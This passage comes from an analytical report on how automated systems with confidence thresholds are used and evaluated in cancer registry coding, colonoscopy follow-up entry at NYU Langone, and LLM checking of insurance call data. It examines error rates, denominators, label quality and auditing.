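The NCI and the US Department of Energy built the registries' auto-coding software, OncoIE. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, reports that OncoIE was trained on 2.5 million pathology reports and that 22 registries had it by September 2024, four of them outside SEER. Georgia, Utah and Louisiana were the first to use it, in 2021.

*Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter in the manual for SEER's data system, gives the current rules. For each report, the software returns six yes-or-no flags, one for the whole report and one for each of five items. If the flag for the whole report is "yes", the system enters the codes without human review. SEER puts accuracy for these reports above 97%, both for each item and for all the items combined.

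If that flag is "no" but the software is confident in each item, the system auto-codes some of the reports and sends a random sample to staff as a quality check. The sample is 10% in SEER's flow chart *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023). Any other report goes to the review queue, except that when only the subsite is in doubt, the system can usually enter the organ with a code for "part not stated", which loses detail but isn't wrong.

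The chapter describes no random check of the reports that received a "yes" for the whole report. Conflicts with other records of the same patient may expose some errors in these reports, but the registries would need to audit a sample of them as well to know whether their accuracy still exceeds 97%.

In the queue, a coder sees up to three suggestions for each item, with their scores. SEER warns that the scores only rank the suggestions and aren't probabilities, and that all three suggestions may be wrong.

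In March 2024, the NCI reported that the software auto-coded 23 to 27% of pathology reports with over 98% accuracy, which saved about 14,000 hours of work a year. By September, Hanson put the auto-coded share at about 32%, still with over 98% accuracy. At 98%, up to 200 of every 10,000 auto-coded reports would contain an error. Hanson also gives a count of about 270,000 reports, but this is almost exactly 32% of SEER's 850,000 annual diagnoses, so it may be an estimate based on diagnoses. If so, the true number of reports is probably higher, since many patients have several reports.

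The NCI had hoped to reach 50% by the end of 2024. The December 2025 manual includes no coverage figure, and the 32% appears to be the latest public figure.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the software it develops has played a large part in cutting the delay in cancer reporting from 22 months to 14, and that the next goal is two months. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*, describe a SEER pilot that submitted data about two months after the end of the diagnosis year. After an adjustment for late reports, the pilot's cancer rates were comparable to those from the usual 22-month process. They warn, though, that relying on early submissions alone would leave less opportunity to validate the data.

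European registries seem to keep people more closely involved. *Automated data collection in cancer care* (Roman, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey in which 12 of the 15 responding registries that automate some of their coding said people took part in checking its quality. Only 23 of the 117 registries contacted replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest.

### Why requiring every item lowers coverage

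OncoIE doesn't learn to code first and then apply a threshold to its scores. For each item it has an extra possible answer, "abstain", and it learns during training when to give it. Let q be the probability it assigns to abstaining, and let L be its ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it would give the correct code if it had to answer. Training then minimises

(1 − q) × L + α × log(1 ÷ (1 − q)).

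Abstaining shrinks the first term and increases the second, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. For a given L, the total loss is lowest when 1 − q = α ÷ L, or when q = 0 if L is smaller than α. Suppose α is 0.5. If the model would give the correct code a probability of 0.9, L is only 0.11, so the best q is 0 and the model should answer. At a probability of 0.2, L is 1.61 and the best q is 0.69. The model doesn't have the correct code for a new report, so it has to learn during training which kinds of wording lead to large losses.

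Dhaubhadel and colleagues adjusted α separately for each item in a research model until the model's accuracy on the reports it answered was about 97.5%. The NCI requires more than 97% before registries can use such a model. The data were 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. The model abstained on 0.3% of reports for behaviour, 17.5% for site, 21.5% for laterality, 72.0% for subsite and 78.5% for histology. It answered all five items on only 12.7% of reports.

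As with the 20-field forms earlier, the share of reports on which the model answers every item depends on how often it abstains on several items in the same report. If it abstained on each item independently, it would answer all five on 3.9% of reports. If it abstained on histology whenever it abstained on any other item, the figure would be 21.5%, its answer rate for histology alone. The overlap is only partial, since a report can name the tumour type clearly and never mention which part of the organ it came from.

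Coverage in the registries is higher than 12.7%, but the registries use a different model that also considers other reports on the same case. They can also enter "part not stated" when the subsite is uncertain. This option probably matters a good deal, since subsite was the second hardest item for the research model.

Abstaining also removes some kinds of cancer almost entirely from the auto-coded data. The research model assigned a histology code to about 40% of reports of ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and 41% of reports of small cell lung cancer. It never assigned the code for mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, though 9,258 reports had that label. It abstained on 94.1% of them and gave the other 5.9%, about 550 reports, the wrong code. These errors barely affect overall accuracy because the model coded about 77,000 reports of ductal carcinoma.

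Some of these errors may come from the labels. A registry gives every report on a tumour the same codes, which staff may have taken from other documents. In one example from Dhaubhadel and colleagues, the registry's label is mixed carcinoma, but the report appears to describe only ductal carcinoma. The model predicted ductal, which is reasonable given that text. A person with access to the whole file would do better on such a case, but a confidence threshold based only on the report's text would not reliably flag it for review.

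Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, trained an earlier version of the model on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky and also tested it on reports from Utah and New Jersey. For histology, abstentions rose from 38.8% to 47.4% in the new states, so the model sent more of the unfamiliar reports to people, as it should. But accuracy on the reports it still coded fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. Abstaining prevented only some of the additional errors, and the registries would have needed an audit to find the rest.

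### Deciding whether a report belongs in the registry

Before a report is coded, a second program, OncoID, checks whether it concerns a reportable cancer. Many samples turn out to be harmless, and the NCI notes that registries are authorised to hold information only on cancer cases. Reports that OncoID accepts go on to auto-coding or the review queue. Registries use the rejected reports only to update their records of existing patients. Some registries then delete these reports, though they can keep a random sample for checking.

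This program can't abstain, so each mistake is either a false alarm or a missed report. After a false alarm, a specialist has to spend time reading the report and dismissing it. A missed report may leave a cancer out of the registry, probably without anyone noticing, though another pathology report, a hospital record or a death certificate may bring the same cancer in later. A miss is still clearly worse than a false alarm, and Hanson says that users can choose among four versions of OncoID that balance the two differently.

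The developers trained the first version on Seattle reports because the Seattle registry had complete sets of both reportable and non-reportable ones. According to the NCI slides, its accuracy in Seattle was 99.8%. When the developers trained it on reports from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on reports from 2021 and 2022, accuracy was 99.7%, so they found no sign of drift. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Seattle accuracy of 98.6%, perhaps for a different version.

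Kentucky's registry adopted the Seattle model in November 2023, when most of the state's reporting facilities began sending unfiltered reports. The model raised so many false alarms that staff had substantially more to review. Hands and colleagues suspect that Kentucky's pathologists use different diagnostic terms. The model had done well on later years of reports from the original laboratories, but those results had not revealed this problem.

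### Retraining the filter in Kentucky

Hands and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1.38 million Kentucky reports. A registry specialist had already sorted these reports quickly, with instructions to keep any that might be reportable. The researchers held back another 418,166 reports for testing, 154,580 labeled "reportable" and 263,586 labeled "non-reportable".

They tried three versions. One treated both kinds of error equally in training, and the other two gave reportable reports 15 or 30 times the weight. The counts in this table for the 15-to-1 version come from the paper, and the other counts are calculated from its rounded rates.

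| Model | Missed-case rate | Reports missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 0.010 | about 1,550 | 0.183 | about 48,200 |
| Kentucky, equal weights | 0.024 | about 3,700 | 0.021 | about 5,500 |
| Kentucky, 15 to 1 | 0.003 | 478 | 0.097 | 25,448 |
| Kentucky, 30 to 1 | 0.002 | about 300 | 0.128 | about 33,700 |

The researchers wanted the fewest missed cases with a false-alarm rate below 10%, so they chose a ratio of 15 to 1. On these reports, their model missed about 1,070 fewer cases than the Seattle model and raised nearly 23,000 fewer false alarms.

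The counts also show how much worse a missed report must be than a false alarm to justify each weighting. Moving from equal weights to 15 to 1 avoids about 3,200 misses and adds about 20,000 false alarms, or six for each miss avoided. Moving on to 30 to 1 avoids only about 170 more misses and adds about 8,300 false alarms, or roughly 50 for each. The registry's choice makes sense if missing a report is between six and 50 times as bad as reading one unnecessarily. A registry that considered a miss 100 times as bad should use the 30-to-1 version and find more reviewers. The 10% limit is based on how much work the staff can handle, not on the harm of missing a cancer.

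Hands and colleagues made this choice using the same reports on which they measured the result. With only three candidates and more than 400,000 reports, that should barely inflate the model's measured performance.

A bigger difficulty is where the test reports came from. A specialist had assigned the category for about half of them. The other half, about 209,000, were reports the Seattle model had rejected, and the researchers labelled them all non-reportable although no one had read them. This makes the false-alarm rates hard to compare. In the half that a specialist had sorted, the rate was 81.9% for the Seattle model and 29.0% for the Kentucky model. But many of the non-reportable reports in that half had reached the specialist only because the Seattle model had wrongly accepted them, so its rate was bound to be high. The other half contained only reports it had rejected, which was bound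 to make its rate there low. The overall figure of 18.3% depends on how the researchers mixed the two halves.

The Seattle model flagged 1.8% of the reports it had previously rejected, nearly 3,800 of them, even though the model hadn't changed. Routine software updates and changes in the laboratories' data formats had altered how the registry's system extracted text from the same messages. An audit that checked only for new clinics or new forms would miss this kind of drift, which begins inside the organisation.

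### Misses that nobody has counted

If the Seattle model wrongly rejected a report of a real cancer, the test counts the rejection as correct. If the Kentucky model then flagged the same report, the test counts the flag as a false alarm. The missed-case rates in the table therefore cover only reports that had already passed a filter.

In a small check, Hands and colleagues had specialists review 600 of the test reports without seeing the original labels. Of these, 243 were Seattle rejections, and none proved reportable. By the earlier binomial bound, this rules out an error rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But 1.2% of 209,000 is about 2,500 reports, more than all the misses the researchers counted for either model. The Seattle model's real missed-case rate could therefore be 1% or more than 2%.

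The Kentucky model flagged 4.6% of the Seattle rejections, about 9,600 reports. Any cancers that the Seattle model missed are probably concentrated there, so reading a few hundred of those reports would be a quick way to look for them. It wouldn't find cancers that both models miss. To find those, the registry would need to read a larger random sample of everything it rejects.

Among reports linked to a known case, where misses could be counted, the Kentucky model's miss rate was highest for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum. The rate was 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, the two most common sites in the data. The training data contained few examples of the rare cancers, so the model had less chance to learn the many ways pathologists describe them. Someone studying mouth cancer therefore can't rely on the overall rate of 0.3%, and a simple random audit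 would contain too few mouth cancer reports to help.

### How reliable the labels are

The review of 600 reports, 300 with each label, also tested the labels. Two specialists read each report in full, and a third settled their disagreements. They changed 62 of the "reportable" labels to "non-reportable", and only one "non-reportable" label to "reportable". In that report, the original specialist had chosen "No cancer" although the text gave a new diagnosis of chronic myeloid leukaemia.

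About a fifth of the "reportable" labels were wrong by the reviewers' standard. That isn't surprising, because the specialist who assigned them was working fast and trying not to miss anything reportable. The reviewers also judged each report only on its own text, which is a stricter test than whether it might lead to a case.

The Kentucky model had learned the same pattern, accepting 61 of the 62 reports that the reviewers rejected. If the sample is typical, the test set contains about 31,000 more reports that the model accepted and careful reviewers would reject. Counting them as false alarms would raise the model's false-alarm rate from 9.7% to about 19%, well over the 10% limit. A similar correction would apply to the Seattle model, so retraining still has a benefit, but specialists would find more reports to dismiss in the queue than the 9.7% rate suggests.

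For missed cases, the labels err in the opposite direction. Hands and colleagues reread 30 of the 478 reports that the Kentucky model had supposedly missed and found nothing reportable in 26, including some with an explicit statement that there was no evidence of malignancy. The other four were real misses, all involving rare conditions. At that rate, about 64 of the 478 would be real misses, but the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 150. Among the reports it was fair to test on, the model's true miss rate is therefore probably lower than the published one.

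### Deferring uncertain reports of metastasis

The NCI and the Department of Energy have also developed a model for finding metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body. Registries have no national standard for recording metastases that appear after the first diagnosis, so researchers know little about how often they occur. The model can use an ordinary confidence threshold, deferring to a person when its highest class probability is below 0.955. It was still in testing in September 2024.

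*Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* describes a test of a deep learning model on 60,471 reports from four SEER registries. Specialists had labelled each report as showing metastasis, showing none, or undetermined. Recall was 0.894 when the model had to classify every report. When it deferred 27.1% of reports to people, recall on the rest was 0.969.

Recall here is the share of all reports that the model classified correctly, because it is averaged over the three labels and weighted by how common each is. The term usually means the share of real cases that a model finds. Without deferral, the model misclassified about 6,400 reports. With deferral, it misclassified about 1,370 of the roughly 44,000 reports it kept. The deferred reports therefore contained nearly four fifths of its errors, and its error rate on them was about 31%, compared with about 3%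 on those it kept.

However, according to Hanson, the model deferred 48.2% of reports that showed metastasis but only 17.9% of those that didn't. That left about 7,200 of the 15,000 reports with metastasis for people to review. Metastasis appeared in about 25% of all reports, but in only about 18% of those the model kept. A registry that published figures before its staff had reviewed the deferred reports would make metastasis look much rarer than it is, even if the model had correctly classified every report it kept.

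## Entering colonoscopy follow-up dates at NYU Langone Health

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York and Florida, lets software enter in a patient's record the date when the next colonoscopy is due. This examination of the bowel finds cancers early and lets doctors remove polyps, growths that sometimes become cancerous. A wrong date can delay the patient's care, rather than distort a statistic as a wrong code in a cancer registry does.

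Many patients have their colonoscopy elsewhere, and the outside clinic sends the report by fax, post or email. Staff scan it into the patient's record, but the due date for the next colonoscopy is a separate field in a list of preventive tests. Unless someone types in the date the report recommends, the field defaults to ten years. That is the standard interval for adults at normal risk, but someone with polyps may need to return in three, five or seven years.

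Clinicians seldom change the default interval of ten years. Stevens, Nagler and colleagues (2024) found in *Pathology-Driven Automation to Improve Updating Documented Follow-Up Recommendations* that 88.7% of 9,824 colonoscopy patients at NYU Langone had a ten-year interval in their records. In May 2023 the hospital began setting the interval automatically from coded pathology results, and the share fell to 42.8% among the next 19,340 patients. The default was not necessarily wrong for everyone whose interval changed, because most of the change was to seven years, and the hospital's rules choose the shorter end when the guidelines give a range.

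### From fax to patient record

Outside reports don't come with coded results, so the hospital built a second system to read them. Stevens (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation*, describes how it works:

1. A document-management program collects the scanned reports in a queue.
2. A model checks that each document is a colonoscopy report, then extracts the patient's identity, the report date and the recommended follow-up. The hospital trained the model on 7,021 documents, about 91% of them colonoscopy reports.
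3. If the model's confidence is above 70%, the report goes onto a spreadsheet, marked as ready. Otherwise it goes to a review queue.
4. A software robot takes each ready report and opens the patient's record, operating the screens as a clerk would. It follows fixed steps and doesn't learn.
5. The robot either writes the new date or logs the rule that stopped it. Afterwards it sends managers a summary.

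Suppose a report from March 2024 recommends another colonoscopy "in 3–5 years". The robot uses the earlier end of a range, so it enters March 2027. The default would have been March 2034.

### Rules that can block a confident reading

Nine rules stop the robot from writing a date, however confident the model is. The table combines those with similar purposes.

| The robot writes nothing if | What the rule prevents |
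| --- | --- |
| The new interval is longer than the one in the record | Delaying a patient's return |
| A clinician has set a due date since the procedure, or the patient has a personal screening interval | Overriding a clinician |
| The follow-up is more than ten years away, or the spreadsheet has no usable date | Entering an implausible reading |
| The procedure date doesn't match the document, or the robot can't find the patient or the order for the colonoscopy | Using the wrong report or record |
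| The patient's age puts them outside routine screening | Recalling someone who isn't due for screening |

The first rule limits the harm from a misreading, because a misread interval can move a colonoscopy earlier than the date already in the record but not later. Suppose a clinic recommends three years, the record has the default of ten, and the model reads the recommendation as eight. The robot enters eight years, which is five years too long but still two years shorter than the default. If the model reads 13 years, the robot writes nothing. Misreading ten years as one would still bring the patient back nine years early for an unnecessary procedure with a small risk of bleeding or perforation.

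A higher threshold doesn't give that protection, because although it should make misreadings rarer, one that gets through can be just as harmful. Without the first rule, a single confident error could move a patient from a three-year interval to a ten-year one, whether the threshold is 70% or 99%. The model's score also doesn't indicate whether the hospital should use the date at all. If a patient had another colonoscopy in 2021, the date from a 2015 report is the wrong one to enter, even if the model read it perfectly.

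The protection looks weaker compared with a person reading the report, who would probably have entered three years in the first example. An entry of eight years may also look as if somebody has already dealt with it, which makes a correction less likely. The rule, at least as Stevens states it, also works in only one direction, so if the robot wrongly enters one year, a later report recommending ten can't undo the mistake. A clinician would have to change it.

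### What the test on 690 reports found

In August and September 2023, before launch, the hospital drew four random samples totaling 690 outside reports. Clinical analysts read every report and checked what the system had done with it.

| Route | Outcome | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for the robot | Correct date written | 188 |
| Ready for the robot | Stopped by a rule | 74 |
| Ready for the robot | Wrong date written | 3 |
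| Sent to the review queue | Report contained no follow-up date | 295 |
| Sent to the review queue | Report contained a date that the model missed | 130 |

Stevens gives an overall accuracy of 80.7%, counting the 188 correct updates, the 74 blocked ones and the 295 reports with no date as successes. The other 133 reports were 130 missed dates and three wrong entries. A missed date leaves the record unchanged and the report in a queue where someone may still find it, whereas a wrong entry changes the record. No hospital should use a system with three missed dates and 130 wrong entries, but its accuracy would also be 80.7%.

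Each kind of error needs its own rate, and the rate depends on the denominator.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many incoming reports led to a wrong entry? | 3 of 690 | 0.4% |
| How many reports above the threshold led to a wrong entry? | 3 of 265 | 1.1% |
| How many of the dates written were wrong? | 3 of 191 | 1.6% |
| How many of the dates in the reports did the model miss? | 130 of 395 | 32.9% |
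| How many reports in the queue contained a date? | 130 of 425 | 30.6% |

The relevant error rate for someone relying on a date the robot wrote is 1.6%. This is the selective risk, because the robot auto-approved only the 191 dates that it wrote. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few errors, and the exact 95% confidence interval extends to 4.5%. The 0.4% figure is lower mainly because it includes hundreds of reports for which the robot wrote nothing.

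The paper appears to use the wrong denominator for its 95% interval for the rate of missed dates. The interval, 29.4 to 36.4%, has the width expected from a sample of 690, but only 395 reports contained a date, which gives about 28.3 to 37.5%. The system found 265 of those 395 dates, or 67.1%. In the model's own tests, it found 86.7% of report dates, almost 20 points more, and 99.9% of intervals. Stevens says the system was slightly less accurate at finding a valid date than the model had been in those tests, but the system's 80.7% accuracy includes all the reports with no date to find, so 67.1% is the fairer figure to compare.

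*Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier abstract submitted in March 2025, gave no error rate. Its estimate was that the system increased "documentation accuracy" by 27.2%, which is the 188 correct updates divided by 690. Some of those updates only confirmed that ten years was right, so the real gain must be smaller. The published abstract replaced this estimate with the overall accuracy and the rate of missed dates, but it still leaves out the three wrong entries.

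In all three errors, the model had read the date correctly but the rules failed, and the robot used an older report or overrode a clinician's change. The team then changed the robot's steps to check for both. A higher confidence threshold would probably not have prevented these errors. None of the 191 dates written was misread, so the misreading rate is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, based on a binomial bound.

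However, the team made fixes between the four rounds of testing, and Stevens reports only the combined results. These cover several versions of the system, so the one that went live may have been better than the figures suggest. A date counted as "correct" if it matched the colonoscopy report, but laboratory results on a polyp can later change the recommended interval, so even an accurately copied date may need replacing.

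### Why 70%?

Stevens doesn't explain why the threshold was 70%. It appears among the project's starting constraints, along with using existing technology, not overriding clinicians and needing no human intervention after scanning. It doesn't seem to come from a comparison of thresholds on test data.

A figure that low could still be reasonable. Under the earlier cost rule, if a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error and 28% of the queued records stay wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.28, or 0.70. An error rate of 28% would be very high for careful reviewers, but it is quite plausible for a queue that staff rarely get to, because most of its records would keep the ten-year default. The first blocking rule also makes a low threshold easier to defend, because it reduces the likely cost of an error.

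This reasoning only works if the scores are calibrated, and the paper gives no evidence on whether they are. If the scores were calibrated and most were just above 70%, the model should have misread more than a quarter of the written dates, but the analysts found no misread dates. So either most scores were much higher than 70% or the scores understate the model's accuracy.

A lower threshold might therefore have recovered some of the 130 missed dates. But Stevens reports that attempts to make the model more sensitive led it to extract incorrect dates, which the team considered worse than missing some. The paper doesn't give the number of extra dates the team found this way or how many were wrong. Without a curve of coverage against selective risk, nobody outside the hospital can tell whether the 70% threshold was a good choice.

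### Fifteen months of live use

Hospital staff started by running reports through the live system ten at a time, checking each batch before starting the next, until they judged that the system was working properly. This method is good for catching gross failures, such as a robot typing into the wrong field, but poor for measuring a low error rate. At the error rate in the validation test, a batch of ten reports would have about a 4% chance of including a wrong entry, and staff would have to check about 16 batches to have an even chance of seeing one.

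The system went live across the hospital network on 4 October 2023 and had processed 16,563 outside reports by the end of 2024. Of these, 5,841 (35.3%) met the threshold, slightly below the 38.4% in the validation test. The robot entered a date for 4,512 of those (27.2% of all reports), and the rules blocked entry for the other 1,329.

| Reason for stopping | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Patient outside the standard screening age | 485 |
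| Clinician had already updated the date | 398 |
| Patient had a personal screening interval | 225 |
| Record showed a more recent procedure | 189 |
| Procedure date didn't match the document | 32 |

These five reasons account for every blocked report, so none is listed as blocked for lengthening an interval. That doesn't make the first rule useless. Most patients probably had the ten-year default, which leaves little room for a longer interval, and a clinician's choice of a shorter one would usually have triggered another rule.

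At an error rate of 1.6%, about 70 of the 4,512 dates would be wrong, and at the upper bound of 4.5%, about 200 would be. The corrected rules may have lowered the number of errors, and new report formats may have raised it. No follow-up measuring it appears to have been published.

The paper contains no results for the review queue either. The queue received 10,722 reports, and about 3,300 of them contained a date if the share was the same as in the validation test. Reviewers would have to open more than three reports for each date they found, because the queue mixes readings the model was unsure of with reports that contain no recommendation. Stevens mentions manual processes as a backup but doesn't say how many of these reports anyone read. The missing dates may well matter more to patients than the 70 or so wrong ones.

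Monitoring after launch seems to have been light. Stevens says the process was likely to remain "largely unsupervised" and that the hospital doesn't regularly refine the model. The robot's spreadsheet and summaries show how many dates it writes and which rules stop it. They can reveal a breakdown, such as a software update that moves a button the robot needs, but not a wrong date that passed every rule. Auditing a sample would have taken little work. The robot wrote about 300 dates a month, and checking 20 of them each month would have covered 300 dates by the end of 2024, more than the validation test did.

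The hospital has also run a modified version on 80,864 reports of its own from May 2020 to April 2023, updating 58,060 records. Stevens doesn't give an error rate for those.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston filled in the same field without a confidence threshold. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model GPT-4 Turbo was used to extract intervals for 118,181 patients when the hospital changed record systems. Under the original plan, more than 70% of the intervals would have been defaults longer than the patient needed. The extracted intervals were automatically checked for values under six months or over ten years. Such checks can catch errors like the 45-year interval that the older GPT-4 produced in early testing from advice to return at age 45, but not plausible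 ones like the seven-year interval that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from a letter with no colonoscopy recommendation.

Each entry at Beth Israel includes a note with the name of the source document and a request for the clinician to confirm the date. The note makes checking easier, but the date is already in the record before the clinician confirms it. Mohapatra and colleagues have little data on what happened after launch. NYU Langone likewise relies on clinicians to override a date they disagree with, but the earlier study by Stevens and colleagues suggests that they often don't. In a review of 100 in-house patients, there were 46 whose automated date followed the guidelines but whose clinician had recommended an earlier return. Clinicians changed the date in the record for only 15 of those 46.

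## Checking insurance benefits collected by phone

NYU Langone used fixed rules to stop its robot from writing bad dates. A company that makes phone calls about health insurance has published a test of another method, in which a second model checks what the first one recorded.

Before treatment starts, a US clinic often has to find out what the patient's insurer will cover, a step called benefit verification. CAQH (2025), which tracks the industry's paperwork, reports that medical plans handle 96% of these checks fully electronically. Phone calls are part of the remainder, and *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) puts their number at more than 500 million in 2024.

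Infinitus sells an AI caller that rings the insurer, works through the phone menu and questions a human representative. Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025), in *Auto Review*, studied 9,456 of its calls from February to July 2024. All four authors worked for Infinitus. They concentrated on the three fields that human reviewers had to correct most often:

- the representative's name ("agent name"), wrong in 10.8% of cases
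- the reference number for the call, wrong in 12.9%
- the group number, which identifies the patient's plan, wrong in 9.8%

Some representatives give their name and the date as the reference number, as in "Sabrina A 01012024". If the software transcribes the name as "Rina", both the name and reference number fields are wrong.

These error rates include only the mistakes that reviewers caught, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

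### Judging a value or extracting it again

The calling software has to keep up with a live conversation. A checker that runs after the call can take longer and use the whole transcript. It then either auto-approves each value or sends it to a person.

Qamar and colleagues built two versions of the checker. In what they call direct verification, the model receives the transcript and the recorded value and judges whether the value is correct. In direct extraction, it receives only the transcript and the name of the field, and extracts the value itself. The system then approves the recorded value only if it matches the extracted one.

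Judging the recorded value is more forgiving than extracting it again. If the transcript has a stray "8" in a group number, a model that can see the recorded value may recognise the error and approve the value anyway. A model extracting the number afresh may copy the "8", and the mismatch sends a correct value to human review. But a judging model can also accept a plausible wrong value, which would pass the extraction check only if the new reading contained the same mistake.

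The two readings can share mistakes, though. When Qamar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 the audio instead of the transcript, its wrong approvals involved errors like the speech recogniser's, with extra zeros, missing digits and common names in place of rare ones.

For judging, they compared Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The XGBoost model used features such as the expected format of a group number, past results for the customer and insurer, and values extracted by language models. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on their own examples.

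Under their instructions, the judging models should trust "C as in Charlie" over a badly transcribed letter. As printed, the instructions also include an example in which a spoken "123 456 789" becomes 1234567890. This may be only a misprint, but the extra zero is the kind of error the checker is supposed to catch.

### Correcting the transcript

Many of the checker's mistakes start with the speech recogniser, which confuses similar sounds and drops digits from long numbers. Qamar and colleagues trained a model to repair the relevant lines of the transcript, without paying anyone to correct transcripts by hand:

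1. They took the representative's replies to the question about a field, with the recogniser's ten best guesses at the wording.
2. They gave Gemini the ten guesses and the value that a human reviewer had confirmed, and asked it to pick the guess that fitted best.
3. They asked Gemini to fix whatever in that guess still disagreed with the confirmed value.
4. They trained a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to produce the repaired line from the ten guesses alone.

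On a new call, nobody knows the right value yet, so Mistral uses the ten guesses to repair lines of the transcript. The system puts the repaired lines back into the transcript before the checker reads it.

The repair helped extraction. Averaged over the three fields, it approved 42.0% of correct values, up from 37.5%, and about 98% of the values it approved were still correct. The effect on judging was mixed. Gemini approved fewer correct values in every field, and the share of correct group numbers that XGBoost approved fell from 89.7% to 66.1%.

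The team also tried to improve recognition by fine-tuning another recogniser, Whisper. This cut its word error rate on the relevant answers from 76% to 35%, but it still dropped digits and letters from long values, especially when the pattern was new.

### Precision and recall of the approvals

Precision is the share of approved values that are correct, or one minus selective risk. Recall is the share of correct values that the checker approves. It differs from coverage, which also counts the wrong values that get approved. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages for calls from 10 to 12 July 2024.

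| Checker | Agent name | Reference number | Group number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, judging | 95.7 / 66.2 | 96.4 / 86.0 | 97.5 / 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, judging | 93.7 / 88.3 | 93.6 / 79.5 | 94.9 / 95.1 |
| Gemini, judging (repaired transcript) | 96.0 / 80.1 | 95.7 / 72.2 | 98.2 / 59.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, judging (repaired transcript) | 91.9 / 99.9 | 93.9 / 99.4 | 95.6 / 99.3 |
| Gemini, extracting (repaired transcript) | 97.8 / 47.7 | 97.9 / 35.7 | 99.2 / 42.6 |

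The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had the highest F1 score for all three fields, with 0.957 for agent names, 0.966 for reference numbers and 0.974 for group numbers.

The test calls came only a week after the last training calls, so the results don't show how any of these checkers would perform under drift, such as an insurer changing the format of its group numbers.

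### What this means for 1,000 agent names

A precision of 91.9% is only 2.7 percentage points better than having no checker. If 10.8% of agent names are wrong, approving every name gives a precision of 89.2%.

Coverage, the share of names approved, equals the share of names that are correct × recall ÷ precision. For the fine-tuned model that is 0.892 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.9192, or about 97%. Out of every 1,000 names, the model approves 969, of which 78 (8.08%) are wrong. That is about seven in ten of the 108 wrong names.

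The last column in the next table uses the figures from the earlier threshold example: $1 for a review, $50 for an error, and 2% of values still wrong after review.

| Checker | F1 | Approved | Wrong among approved | Sent to review | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, judging | 0.957 | 969 | 78 | 31 | $3,980 |
| None, approve everything | 0.943 | 1,000 | 108 | 0 | $5,400 |
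| GPT-3.5, judging | 0.909 | 840 | 53 | 160 | $2,950 |
| Gemini, judging | 0.873 | 744 | 30 | 256 | $1,990 |
| XGBoost, judging | 0.782 | 617 | 27 | 383 | $2,090 |
| Gemini, extracting | 0.641 | 435 | 10 | 565 | $1,620 |
| None, review everything | – | 0 | – | 1,000 | $2,000 |

XGBoost approves about 62% of names, and 4.3% of those it approves are wrong, so it lets through a quarter of the errors. Gemini's judging looks better for this field because it approves more names and a smaller share of them are wrong. Only extraction is clearly cheaper than having people review everything.

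These counts assume that the 10.8% error rate Qamar and colleagues give for the data in general also holds for the test calls. The rate in the test calls can't be much lower, because the fine-tuned model's precision and recall are only possible together if at least 8% of the test names were wrong. If 15% were wrong, the model would still let through about half of the errors, rather than seven in ten.

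### Why F1 favours approving too much

In the table, approving every name gets an F1 of 0.943. For both agent names and reference numbers, approving everything gets a higher F1 than every judging model except the fine-tuned one.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) explains why. It proves that when a score carries no information, labelling every case positive maximises expected F1. Here, that means approving everything. Because most cases here really are positive, the resulting F1 is close to 1. A checker can therefore score well on F1 mostly because the calling software was usually right.

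They also proved that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can never be above 0.5, however much harm an error does. If the best F1 is 0.957, the threshold is about 0.48, so maximising F1 means approving some names that are more likely to be wrong than right. With the costs above, the earlier rule gives a threshold of 0.96.

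F1 treats a wrong approval and an unnecessary review as equally bad. For agent names, the fine-tuned model is the best of the published options only when an error is between about one and four and a half times as bad as a review. That might be true of a misspelt first name, but it's hard to believe of a group number that a clinic needs to get treatment approved.

F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. If wrong names are the positive class, approving everything scores 0 instead of 0.943, and the fine-tuned model's score drops to about 0.43. Qamar and colleagues found the fine-tuned model's advantage over XGBoost statistically significant, but they used McNemar's test, which compares how often each model decides correctly and treats approving a wrong name the same as failing to approve a correct one.

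A better procedure is to set the largest acceptable selective risk and then choose the checker with the highest coverage within that limit. For agent names, that is Gemini's judging at a limit of 5% and extraction at 3%. For group numbers at 3%, it is XGBoost, which approves about 83% of values and is wrong on 2.5% of those it approves. But the paper gives only one precision and one recall for each checker, so a checker that looks too lenient here might do well at a stricter threshold.

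Qamar and colleagues don't recommend choosing a method by F1 alone either. They consider it worse to pass a wrong value to a customer than to send a correct one to review, and they suggest judging for less important fields and extraction for critical ones.

### The checker in daily use

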